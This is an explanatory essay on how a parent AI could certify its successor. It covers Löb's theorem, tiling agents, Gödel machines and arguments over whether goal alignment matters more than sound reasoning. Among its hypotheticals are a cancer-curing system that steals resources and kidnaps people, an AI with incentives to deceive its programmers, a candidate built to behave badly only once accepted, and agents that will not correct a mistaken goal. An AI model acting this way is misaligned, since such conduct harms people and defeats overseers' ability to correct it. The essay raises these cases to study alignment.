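# Sound reasoning and aligned goals in a successor AI

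## What certifying a successor AI would have to show

An AI system that does AI research may one day have to approve its own replacement, which could be a new version of the same program, a model it has trained, or a system it has designed from scratch. The older system is the *parent* and the newer one is its *successor*. People need grounds for trusting the successor before it goes into use. As long as they can read the code and repeat the tests, they can establish those grounds themselves. Certification is harder when the work is too long or difficult for them to check unaided, because they then have to rely mostly on the parent's approval.

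Parts of this arrangement already exist, since AI systems do some of the research behind new ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that propose changes to themselves, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new set of trained weights, and an automated gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate may be a test suite, a model trained to score outputs, or an AI reviewer. It has to decide after a finite amount of checking, but whether the changed agent is really better depends on everything that agent will go on to do, which may continue without end.

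### Three claims about a successor

The claim that a successor AI is trustworthy combines three claims. The *reasoning claim* is that the successor's conclusions are true. The *pursuit claim* is that it takes an action only if it has concluded that the action serves the stated goal, G, as specified in the code, the formalism or the training objective. The *goal claim* is that G is what people want.

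Suppose a woman gives her savings to a financial adviser with a written instruction to keep the money safe and have it ready for a new roof in three years. The adviser misreads a company's accounts, sincerely concludes that its bonds are safe, and buys them, and the company defaults. Only his reasoning has failed. In a second case, he knows which deposit account would meet her needs but puts the money into a fund that pays him a commission. His reasoning and the instruction were sound, but he did not act on what he knew. In a third case, the instruction was careless and asked for the highest return over ten years. He works out the best portfolio and buys it faithfully, but the market is down in the third year, when she needs the money for the roof. A harder qualifying exam might have prevented the first loss, but not the other two.

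If a successor acts only when it has concluded that its action serves G, and its conclusions are true, then its actions serve G. Showing that they also serve anything people care about requires the claim about its goals. Moser and colleagues give a formal case in which that last step fails. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the gate can measure and lowers the true score, even though the gate measures its own score correctly.

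### Alignment and the three challenges

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote a research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley that set much of the vocabulary for this problem. They call a smarter-than-human system *aligned* if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The agenda sets out three challenges:

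- building an agent that will reliably pursue the goals people give it;
- specifying beneficial goals formally;
- making sure that the agent assists its programmers as they improve its design, given that early systems will contain mistakes.

The reasoning claim and the pursuit claim both fall under the challenge of reliable pursuit. An agent that met this challenge "can at least be aligned with some end goal". The goal claim corresponds to the challenge of specifying beneficial goals. Tolerance of human error matches none of the three claims, because it concerns what happens when one of them turns out to be false and people need to correct the system. It would be unnecessary if the parent's certificates were never wrong, but no one should expect that, so it remains a separate requirement for a successor.

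Soares and Fallenstein say that a highly reliable design does not guarantee a good outcome. Their example is a system built to cure cancer that steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. The system may have reasoned without error in pursuing the goal it had. Its operators meant something closer to curing cancer without doing anything bad, and "anything bad" depends on a great deal of shared human background that nobody wrote down. It would not be enough for the system to work out what they meant, because knowing the intended goal does not by itself replace the goal the system acts on. Similarly, people know that natural selection attached pleasure to sex because sex leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives.

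Where mistakes could be catastrophic, Soares and Fallenstein also want a formal understanding of why confidence in the system is justified, and they do not accept testing plus intuition as a substitute. A proof is the obvious candidate, but there are limits, studied in mathematical logic, on what a system can prove about reasoning like its own.

### Consistency is weaker than soundness

A *formal system* consists of axioms, which are the sentences it starts from, and rules of inference for deriving further sentences. There must be a mechanical way to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check a proof line by line. A system is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. It is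 *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. These definitions, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, concern only which sentences the system can derive. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is also true.

(Moser and colleagues use "sound" for something else. Their gate is sound if it never accepts a change that fails to be an improvement, which is a property of the reviewer. A gate that rejects everything is sound in their sense, whatever the reasoning of the systems it reviews.)

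Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. The standard counterexample starts from Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. "PA is inconsistent" then becomes "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". The counterexample, PA*, is PA with that sentence added as a new axiom.

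If PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally accept, so is PA*. If PA* led to a contradiction, PA could disprove the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, and so prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. Yet PA* proves a falsehood in one line, because its new axiom is false. For each particular number, PA* proves that the number does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. These results don't contradict each other, because PA* never proves of any specific number that it codes such a proof.

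The error would have practical consequences. Suppose a program goes through PA proofs one after another and stops at the first proof of 0 = 1. PA* proves that the program will stop, but it will run forever. A successor that reasoned in PA* could wait indefinitely for the result without contradicting itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions a related failure called the procrastination paradox. According to the survey, agents that trust their future selves without any reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and they put tasks off forever because they can always do them later.

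Consistency does guarantee that some theorems are true. Suppose a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves that no number has a certain property, and a computer can check whether any given number has it. Then no number has the property, because the system could verify any actual counterexample and would contradict itself. This covers claims such as "this program will never output X", but not "this program will eventually output X". For claims of the latter kind, logicians use 1-consistency, a condition between consistency and soundness that PA* does not meet. A system with basic arithmetic is 1-consistent exactly when every claim it proves of the form "some number has this checkable property" is true.

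### What a system can prove about its own reasoning

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, people can often establish a system's consistency by a conclusive argument, but they cannot carry out that argument inside the system. A stronger system may be able to prove the first system's consistency, but the same theorem applies to the stronger system.

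Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what a system of this kind can prove about its own soundness. Such a system cannot define truth for its own language, so it has no single sentence meaning "everything this system proves is true". The closest substitute is the *soundness schema*, the set of statements "if the system proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. All of these statements are true of PA, but PA can prove one of them only in the trivial case where it already proves φ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. When φ is 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's theorem again, because "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is another way of stating that PA is consistent.

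A parent needs such general statements because it cannot check a more capable successor's conclusions one at a time in advance. If it could work out everything its successor would do, it would already be as capable. Soares and Fallenstein, who take this "Vingean principle" (named after the writer Vernor Vinge) from earlier work, contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Program verification might show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. A general who must run an entire war is harder to verify, because the point of appointing one is to get strategies nobody has thought of. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same contrast for delegation, noting that it is easier to endorse one judgement a second agent has already made than to affirm beforehand that any such judgement it might make is correct.

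So the parent needs to endorse the successor's reasoning as a whole. But it cannot prove, in its own logic, that a successor using the same logic reasons soundly. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The natural proof would rest on two premises, that the successor reasons as the parent does and that the parent's reasoning is sound. The second premise is the soundness schema, which the parent's logic cannot prove, by Löb's theorem.

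### Soundness in a neural network

The AI systems that laboratories now build are neural networks, not formal systems. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of numerical weights set by training. It has no list of axioms, and any beliefs it has are not theorems. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, and by the strict definition, a single false answer would make it unsound. The strict definition of consistency also fits poorly, because in classical logic one contradiction lets a system prove every sentence, whereas a network that contradicts itself about a date does not go on to assert that 0 = 1.

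Three measures can stand in for soundness, and all are matters of degree. *Accuracy* is the share of the network's conclusions on some set of questions that are true. *Calibration* is how closely the network's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. *Validity* is whether each line of a written chain of reasoning follows from the lines before it.

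Accuracy, calibration and valid reasoning all fall short of what a parent would want. A successor that is accurate on one set of questions may not be accurate on the questions it later faces, and measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which people lack once they can no longer check the work. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving the long-run average chance of rain every morning, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Valid steps guarantee a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and the steps a network writes out may not be the computation that produced its answer.

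Checking the steps is itself fallible. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that language models catch only some of the errors in their own written reasoning, but proves that self-checking is still guaranteed to improve results if the checker's errors stay within suitable bounds. The paper uses small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that work without natural language, so evaluators would have to measure whether each large model meets the condition.

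Builders of self-improving systems mostly measure whether a change helps rather than proving that it does. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews later practical systems and finds that they have replaced such proofs with statistical approximations. The Huxley Gödel Machine, for instance, estimates the long-term fitness of a whole line of descendants, while a system called STOP judges changes to its program by performance on external benchmarks.

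An agent that proves things about the world must still assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its own memory, so *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates. That seems right for a claim such as "this policy will reduce deaths", but less so for a claim about what a piece of code can output, which depends on far fewer assumptions about the world. MIRI's researchers did not expect real agents to run on proofs alone. The abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* defends formal proof only as the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Soares and Fallenstein add that many of the Gödelian obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. For a neural network, then, the theorems strictly apply to whatever part of its certification is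 a proof, and how far they describe the rest is an open question.

### Which part incompleteness limits

Gödel's and Löb's theorems appear to apply only to the claim that a successor reasons soundly. A successor whose every conclusion was true could still act on something other than G, or serve a G that nobody should have written. If these failures are more likely or worse than unsound reasoning, the Löbian obstacle affects the less important part of certification, and a parent that overcame it would still have most of its work to do.

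However, a proof of the pursuit claim, or of as much of the goal claim as anyone can formalise, is also a proof in some formal system, and can be trusted only as far as that system is sound. Self-reference can also cause trouble even when no one is assessing the successor's reasoning. Moser and colleagues show that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof builds a candidate that computes the gate's verdict on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected.

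Incompleteness may limit only the less important part of what a parent must certify about its successor. That depends on whether the theorems apply to the claims about the successor's goals and its pursuit of them, and on how often those claims are false for systems that reason well.

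## The logical model of an agent that builds its successor

The Löbian obstacle comes from a small formal model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote for MIRI. In the model, a parent and its successor reason in the same logic, T, which includes Peano arithmetic. They share a goal, G, which is a sentence that is either true or false, so there are no degrees of success. Each agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action will bring about G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a design *tiling* if agents with that design approve successors with the same design, so that it repeats like identical tiles on a floor.

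Building a successor is an action, so the parent has to prove that building it will bring about G. The parent does not know what the successor will do, so it has to construct this proof using only its own logic and the successor's code.

### The parent's argument

In the formulas below, do(b) means "the successor takes action b", □φ means "T proves φ", and the arrow means "if … then".

The parent starts by reading the code. It sees that the program can reach an action only by finding a proof, so it can prove the *acting rule* for every action b:

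do(b) → □(do(b) → G)

If the successor takes action b, then T proves that taking b brings about G. The parent can prove this ordinary fact about the successor's program if the program's structure is clear enough, although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program.

The acting rule tells the parent only that a proof exists. To conclude that the action really works, the parent needs the *soundness premise*:

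□(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G)

If T proves that taking b brings about G, then taking b does bring about G. From the acting rule and the soundness premise, the parent gets, for every b:

do(b) → G

The parent has reached this conclusion without working out which action the successor will choose. It still needs to know that the successor will do something, because a successor that searches for a proof forever achieves nothing. The mathematician Nik Weaver makes this a separate premise when he restates the model in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He notes that the premise may be trivial, for instance if a slow brute-force method of achieving G is already known and the successor's job is to find a faster one. With that premise, the parent can conclude that building the successor brings about G, so its own rule permits it to build the successor.

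The acting rule, under which the successor acts only when it has concluded that its action serves G, is the pursuit claim. The soundness premise is the reasoning claim, restricted to conclusions about actions. Weaver's extra premise concerns whether the successor gets anything done, which is a matter of competence and belongs to none of the three claims. The goal claim does not appear in the argument. G stands for whatever someone wrote down, and the proof ends with the conclusion that G will come about. Showing that people would want this outcome would take a further premise, which cannot be expressed in the model.

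Löb's theorem blocks only one step of this argument, the soundness premise, which says that if a proof exists, what it proves is true. T can establish this premise for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action brings about G, in which case the parent did not need the successor's judgement. The theorem does not block the step from an action to the existence of a proof, which follows from the acting rule.

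### Why the parent cannot prove the soundness premise

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem. It relies on three facts about provability in T:

- If T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check a finished proof.
- T can prove that proofs combine: if φ → χ and φ are both provable, so is χ.
- T can prove □φ → □□φ, that whatever is provable is provably provable.

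It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Gödel's code numbers make such a sentence possible.

Suppose T proves □φ → φ for some φ. The following argument can be carried out inside T. If ψ is provable, then so is what it states, namely □ψ → φ. If ψ is provable, □ψ is provable too. Combining those proofs gives a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ. Since □φ → φ by supposition, it follows that □ψ → φ. This is what ψ states, so T proves ψ. That proof can be checked in T, so T also proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

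The argument applies whether or not φ is true. If φ is "3 × 5 = 12", a logic that could prove "if I prove that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12" would also prove 3 × 5 = 12. A logic that could prove the soundness schema for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence.

A parent can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker logic. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. A parent that reasons in T₁ can prove the soundness premise for a successor that reasons in T₀, since the premise is one of T₁'s axioms. But that successor cannot approve another like itself. A line of agents that starts at T₁₀₀ ends after a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Starting with a logic that contains every Tₙ does not remove the limit, because the first successor has to use some particular Tₙ, and only n more successors can follow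 it.

The goal does not weaken along with the logic, and the last agent in the line pursues the same G as the first.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to stop the descent. According to Weaver, their paper gives two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. He calls the constructions clever but "nonstandard", and thinks they probably have to be nonstandard. In the paper's abstract, reproduced in the announcement post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim only that the obstacle can be avoided, and concede that the underlying puzzles are "only partially addressed".

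### Two registers and a miswritten goal

This invented example applies the argument to a case small enough to work by hand. A computer has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. The owner receives $20 if the numbers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and nothing if nobody touches the registers. Any other result costs the owner $1,000.

Let G be "the sum is 8 and the product is 12". The successor tries pairs of numbers until it can prove that one satisfies G. It finds 2 and 6, writes them, and earns $20. The parent did not have to solve the problem, but it did have to rule out a wrong answer, and the obstacle arises in that step.

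Suppose the successor were to write 3 and 5. By the acting rule, T would then prove that writing 3 and 5 brings about G. T could also confirm, by following the program's steps, that the successor did write 3 and 5, and by multiplying, that the product is 15. T would thus prove both G and its negation. The parent can go through all of this in T and conclude that the successor will write 3 and 5 only if T is inconsistent. It would like to add that T is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem prevents it from proving that in T. (In this example consistency would be enough, because multiplication exposes any wrong answer.)

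Now suppose the person who wrote down G typed 15 instead of 12, but the payments stayed the same. The successor looks for two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 15. It finds 3 and 5, proves that they satisfy G, and writes them, so the owner loses $1,000.

Every step of the parent's argument still holds, since the successor acted only on a proof of a true statement. Suppose the parent reasons in T₁, which has the soundness premise as an axiom, and the successor reasons in T₀, so there is no Löbian obstacle. The parent correctly proves that building the successor will bring about G, and the loss is still $1,000. If the successor's axioms include the table of payments, it can even prove beforehand that the money will be lost. It still writes the numbers, because the acting rule refers only to G. A less capable successor that gave up the search would have left the registers alone and lost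 no money.

The typing error counts against the goal claim only because of where it occurred. If G had been "the owner receives $20" and the 15 had been in the axiom that describes the payments, the successor would still have written 3 and 5, but only after falsely concluding that this pays $20, so its logic would have been unsound. Requiring true axioms would therefore expose the error in the second version but not in the first. Builders can move some of the risk from the goal into the reasoning by stating the goal as a result they care about and leaving the successor to work out what produces it. They still have to choose the result, and an owner who wants the $20 to pay a bill may not want the successor to do whatever it takes to get it.

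Even if G is written correctly, a successor can fail in two other ways. First, its logic may be inconsistent. An inconsistent logic proves every sentence, so the successor can find a proof that writing 1 and 1 brings about G, whether or not it does, and may write them. Second, its logic may be sound, but its code may contain a shortcut that writes 4 and 4 whenever the search has taken more than a second. When the shortcut runs, the successor doesn't act on any of its conclusions, even though they are all true.

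| Successor | Numbers it writes | Result | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 2 and 6 | gains $20 | none |
| G asks for a product of 15 | 3 and 5 | loses $1,000 | goal claim |
| Inconsistent logic | 1 and 1, for example | loses $1,000 | reasoning claim |
| Acts without a proof | 4 and 4 | loses $1,000 | pursuit claim |

In this model, soundness is necessary for the parent to derive G from the acting rule. An unsound successor might still happen to write 2 and 6, but the parent would have no proof that it will. Soundness is not sufficient, because a sound successor can lose the $1,000 in both the shortcut and typing error cases.

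Yudkowsky and Herreshoff intended the design to preserve goals, and their abstract describes a repeating pattern that includes similarity of the offspring's goals. According to the announcement, they used proof because independent risks accumulate over a long series of self-modifications. If each change has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the risk of at least one disaster over a thousand changes is about 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk like this because they all depend on the same axioms, so every step is safe if the axioms are true. The announcement specifically describes changes to code that affects how a system represents or interprets its goals as too dangerous to approve on test scores.

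That is a good reason to want proofs if the goal is right. But the same property harms the builders if the goal is wrong, because a line of successors that copies G perfectly also copies the 15, and the thousandth successor will still write 3 and 5.

The model is also far from any real AI system, as the announcement concedes. The announcement compares the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build such a machine, but someone who could not describe it would be confused about chess. One commenter replied that there are a great many possible models of a self-improving AI and asked why this one should be relevant. That objection applies less to the register example than to the obstacle itself, since the example needs only an agent that competently pursues a goal someone stated wrongly.

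### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) can succeed to different degrees, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents either meet their goal or miss it. Its axioms describe its own hardware and initial program, what the designers know of the environment, and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. Alongside its ordinary work, the machine searches for a proof that switching to some particular new program now would yield more expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds such a proof, it switches to that program.

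Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows closely from this rule. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that switching has a higher expected utility than waiting for the search to find something else. Ordinary improvement by trial and error, by contrast, can get stuck at a program that no small change would improve.

"Optimal" here means optimal according to the utility function in the axioms. Suppose the designers of a Gödel machine give it the two registers and a utility function that awards 20 points for a sum of 8 and a product of 15. The machine may begin with a slow program, prove that a faster one would find 3 and 5 sooner, and switch to it. The theorem still holds, but the switch makes the owner lose $1,000 sooner. The machine will not correct the 15 by rewriting its utility function either, because it would first have to prove that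 the correction scores higher under its current function.

Assuming that the axioms are consistent is also not enough to give the theorem its intended meaning. PA*, for instance, is consistent but wrongly proves that a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will stop. Suppose a Gödel machine reasoned in PA* and its utility function gave a large reward for finishing that search, however long it took. The machine could validly prove that it should switch to the search, which would then run forever without earning the reward. So the designers need axioms that are true as well as consistent, and a utility function that measures what they want.

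The Löbian obstacle also returns if the new program contains a proof searcher like the old one, because the new program's value then depends partly on the switches it will make later. To prove in general that those switches will be beneficial, the machine would have to prove that its own future proofs lead to true conclusions. According to the announcement of the tiling paper, Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs is also underspecified for agents with limited computing power. Practical successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test each change instead of proving that it is beneficial.

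### Changing what permits an action

Several proposals try to let a parent trust a successor that reasons as it does. One is that the parent should believe that its logic is sound. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that every agent already does this when it acts on its own conclusions. A logic consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them, but the truth of its theorems depends on what the symbols refer to, and the rules cannot determine that. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason correctly from them and still be wrong about the game. According to the post, an agent therefore believes in the soundness of its logic from outside that logic, with less than certainty, and revises this belief when its conclusions turn out false. An agent with this belief will accept another agent's proof for the same reason it accepts its own.

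A critic in the comments asked what the agent would do differently if it believed that its logic, T, was sound. In the model, the parent acts only on theorems of T, so a belief that is not a theorem of T does not permit it to build anything. The critic added that if the designers make the belief an axiom, the result is a stronger logic that can prove the original logic sound but not itself. The author replied that the successor does not need to believe that its logic is sound, because the parent's belief is enough.

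The reply works for a single generation, because a parent reasoning in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T₀, but this is only the first step of the descending chain. To build its own successor, the successor needs the same belief, and the parent has no grounds yet for trusting an agent that has it. The critic seems right that the proposal is incomplete without a new rule for when the agent may act.

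Weaver supplies such a rule. He first shows how little an agent can do if it may act only on theorems it has proved itself. If a trusted assistant reports having proved the sentence that would permit an action, the agent cannot act until it has checked the proof line by line. If the agent can show that a proof exists but is astronomically long, it cannot act at all. It may also know that, for every number n, it can prove n has some property, yet be unable to prove that every number has it. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but it can prove that, for every n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Either n does not code such a proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case everything is provable.

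Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, W. Wφ means that φ is *assertible*, which is to say that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The logic includes φ → Wφ but not Wφ → φ, and it does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, self-referential sentences such as "this sentence is not assertible" produce no contradiction. The logic can also prove a single sentence that means "everything this logic proves is assertible", which comes close to proving its own soundness. He then changes the rule of action so that Wφ permits whatever φ permits. When the agent learns that φ is provable, it can infer Wφ and act.

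Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged logic never declares a false arithmetical sentence assertible. Consistency is not enough, as he shows with the system called PA* above. The logic built on PA* proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so an agent that may act on assertible sentences would have permission to do anything. The agent cannot check from within its own system that its axioms are true, so someone outside has to vouch for them.

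To let a parent approve a successor that will itself act, Weaver has each agent show that it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on through many layers, with each generation needing one layer fewer than its parent. An ordinary number could not keep decreasing forever, so he uses an endless series of symbols for numbers with no definite value, each greater than the next. Every finite set of his axioms about these symbols is consistent, so the whole set is too. All the agents reason in the same logic, and the line of successors never has to end. However, a parent learns only that G is assertible to some unspecified and very large degree, which is less than learning that G will happen.

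Weaver also suggests a much simpler arrangement, in which the second agent only proves theorems and the first does all the acting. The pursuit claim is then unnecessary, because the second agent no longer pursues anything. For a machine that modifies itself, this would mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

Neither proposal addresses the goal itself. In the forum post, the parent programs the successor to prove that its actions lead to G, and the two share G by construction. In Weaver's paper, the same symbol stands for the achievement of "some desired goal G" for every agent in the sequence. His derivation works unchanged if that symbol stands for a product of 15. The post comes closer to the problem because it discusses what an agent's symbols refer to, and a goal is made of symbols too. But it discusses this only in relation to the truth of the agent's conclusions.

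### Changing the kind of agent

Ahrenbach changes the rules for belief and knowledge instead. Philosophers and game theorists usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies, and the standard logics imply that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. Ahrenbach keeps the first assumption and drops the second. He replaces the corresponding rule for belief with a weaker one, under which an agent believes something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it.

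Löb's theorem no longer follows, but Ahrenbach's rules for knowledge still seem to allow a contradiction. It comes from the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. This proves the sentence, and agents in Ahrenbach's logic know every theorem, so the agent does know it. The contradiction is a version of a result that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963, and deriving it doesn't require the rule that Ahrenbach removed. His rules for belief, taken alone, avoid it because beliefs may be false.

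The repair is also unavailable to the parent in the tiling model. Ahrenbach gives up the principle that corresponds to □φ → □□φ, but for proofs in arithmetic that principle is a theorem, so the parent cannot drop it. His logics describe an agent whose beliefs are not the theorems of a formal system. They contain no actions or goals, so even a fully successful version would establish only part of the certificate's claim about reasoning and none of its other claims.

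*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of agents that rely on proof. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if the agent at each moment trusts itself at later moments. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents that reason this way tile.

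Demski and colleagues study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have committed itself to before seeing its evidence. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to everything it might observe. They assume that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They acknowledge that we can learn little about trust from this result, because an agent that has decided everything in advance has no later decisions to rely on.

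In the other version, the agent decides one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although pressing green both times would earn more. Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination failures don't occur and that each modification changes only one response. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, even though it cannot predict its later choices.

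The proof assumes that the agent can value a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be, like a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. The paper acknowledges that this almost violates the Vingean principle, that a parent cannot predict what its successor will do. Expectations about one's own expectations also raise problems of self-reference, and the framework the paper cites for handling them is not computationally feasible. The probabilistic setting therefore avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but the agent must still assume something favourable about its own later reasoning. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches that are a long way from offering practical advice.

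Every expectation in these theorems uses the same utility function. A self-modification in their formalism replaces the agent's response to some observation, and the agent judges the new response by its current utility function. If that function mistakenly rewards a product of 15, the agent has no reason to become one that writes 2 and 6, and tiling carries the mistake into every successor.

Demski and colleagues hope eventually to study the case in which the trusting agent is a human and the trusted agent is an AI. They describe this as a version of the alignment problem, and consider it perhaps even more important than trust between AI systems. The theorems assume that the two agents share a utility function. When a human builds an AI, that assumption is the goal claim, and the human cannot take it for granted.

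## The argument over whether trust in a successor's reasoning is the main problem

None of the proofs in the tiling model checks the goal, yet researchers who worried about the goals of AI systems began with reasoning. Part of Soares and Fallenstein's argument for this is that an architecture has to be able to hold some goal reliably before anyone can give it a good one. If a system's goal drifts whenever it rewrites itself, care over the first version's goal will make little difference to the tenth. They think people may well build a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one or becomes one. In that case, the result depends on how well the first system reasons about the change.

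This shows that a finished system needs both a stable design and a good goal, but it doesn't show which is harder to get or that researchers must finish one before starting the other.

Their other argument is that capable AI systems will be able to do much of the research themselves, so people should work on the parts they can't safely delegate. Computer vision can be delegated, because almost any agent with a goal would benefit from seeing better. Designing systems that tolerate human error can't, because a system with incentives to deceive its programmers has no reason to help them build something they can correct. But such a system couldn't be trusted with any other AI problem either. Its goal makes it untrustworthy, so the example is a better argument for working on goals than for working on the Löbian obstacle.

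Soares and Fallenstein also think it is risky to delegate a task before understanding it, and this does apply to reasoning. Someone who understands probability theory could ask a machine for faster approximations to it, but without the theory they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would have trouble telling whether the machine had answered the right question.

They never claim that reasoning is the larger part of the problem. They chose their topics partly because researchers could start making progress on them immediately and few others were trying. They write that reliable agent designs are "only beneficial if" the resulting agent pursues desirable outcomes. They also call it vital to solve the problem of getting a system to learn what to value, and grant that a more intuitive agenda might emphasize this problem more.

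### Christiano's case for leaving the problem to the parent

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on probabilistic logic with MIRI, doubts that stable self-improvement is an especially important safety problem. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, he imagines a parent, A, that has the same preferences as people, represented by a utility function U, and can estimate any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as people can. A can judge whether to build a successor, B, by estimating the expected value of U given that B exists, which it can do as well as people can. If B also maximises U, A should recognise that B's existence tends to be good. A will not predictably overrate or underrate B, so it will give B the right weight in its decision.

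A therefore doesn't need to prove that B's conclusions are true. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats the views of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but can be outweighed by other evidence. He argues that people trust themselves this way because they have observed that they are often right. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they can probably delegate it safely to a human-level AI.

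Soares and Fallenstein accept something close to this in a footnote, where they agree that an agent that reasoned perfectly about the consequences of its knowledge would also reason well about successors. They still want to verify its reasoning about successors separately, because human designers are fallible and a mistake there would be so serious. Much of the disagreement is about how much extra checking this reasoning needs.

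Self-reference poses a problem for Christiano's assumption about estimates. Let X be the sentence "At noon, A gives X a probability below 50%." If A gives X less than 50% at noon, X is true, and if A gives it 50% or more, X is false. Either way, A's noon estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points. Christiano discusses a similar sentence and replies that an agent can change its mind once it learns what it believes. This works after noon, but it doesn't improve the noon estimate. It is unclear whether the value of a successor could depend on the parent's own estimates in a similar way. Demski and colleagues, whose agents also maximise expected utility, needed a strong assumption about self-estimates to prove that their design tiles.

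A bigger gap is that the argument assumes A shares our preferences. If A maximises some other function, V, every step of the argument still works, and A correctly judges that a successor that maximises V will be good according to V. In the register example, a parent that wanted a product of 15 would be an excellent judge of successors that wanted the same. Christiano's argument is a good reason to put the goal claim first, since an aligned and competent parent could handle much of the rest, but it offers no way to establish that the parent is aligned.

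The premise about competence is also weaker than it seems, because A assesses B only as well as people would, which may be badly. If A is well calibrated, it might put the chance that B shares its goal at 60% and rightly refuse to build B. Christiano considers this case, in which careful developers wait while competitors race ahead and let their systems' values change. He replies that if A reasons as well as people do, it would also be as good as they are at engineering reliable systems. The remaining question is how much it helps to do the work early rather than when the need arises.

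### Billions of changes or tens

Whether trust in a successor's reasoning is the main problem depends partly on how many changes the parent has to get right. Fallenstein brought up this number in an exchange about Löb's theorem with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and program verification.

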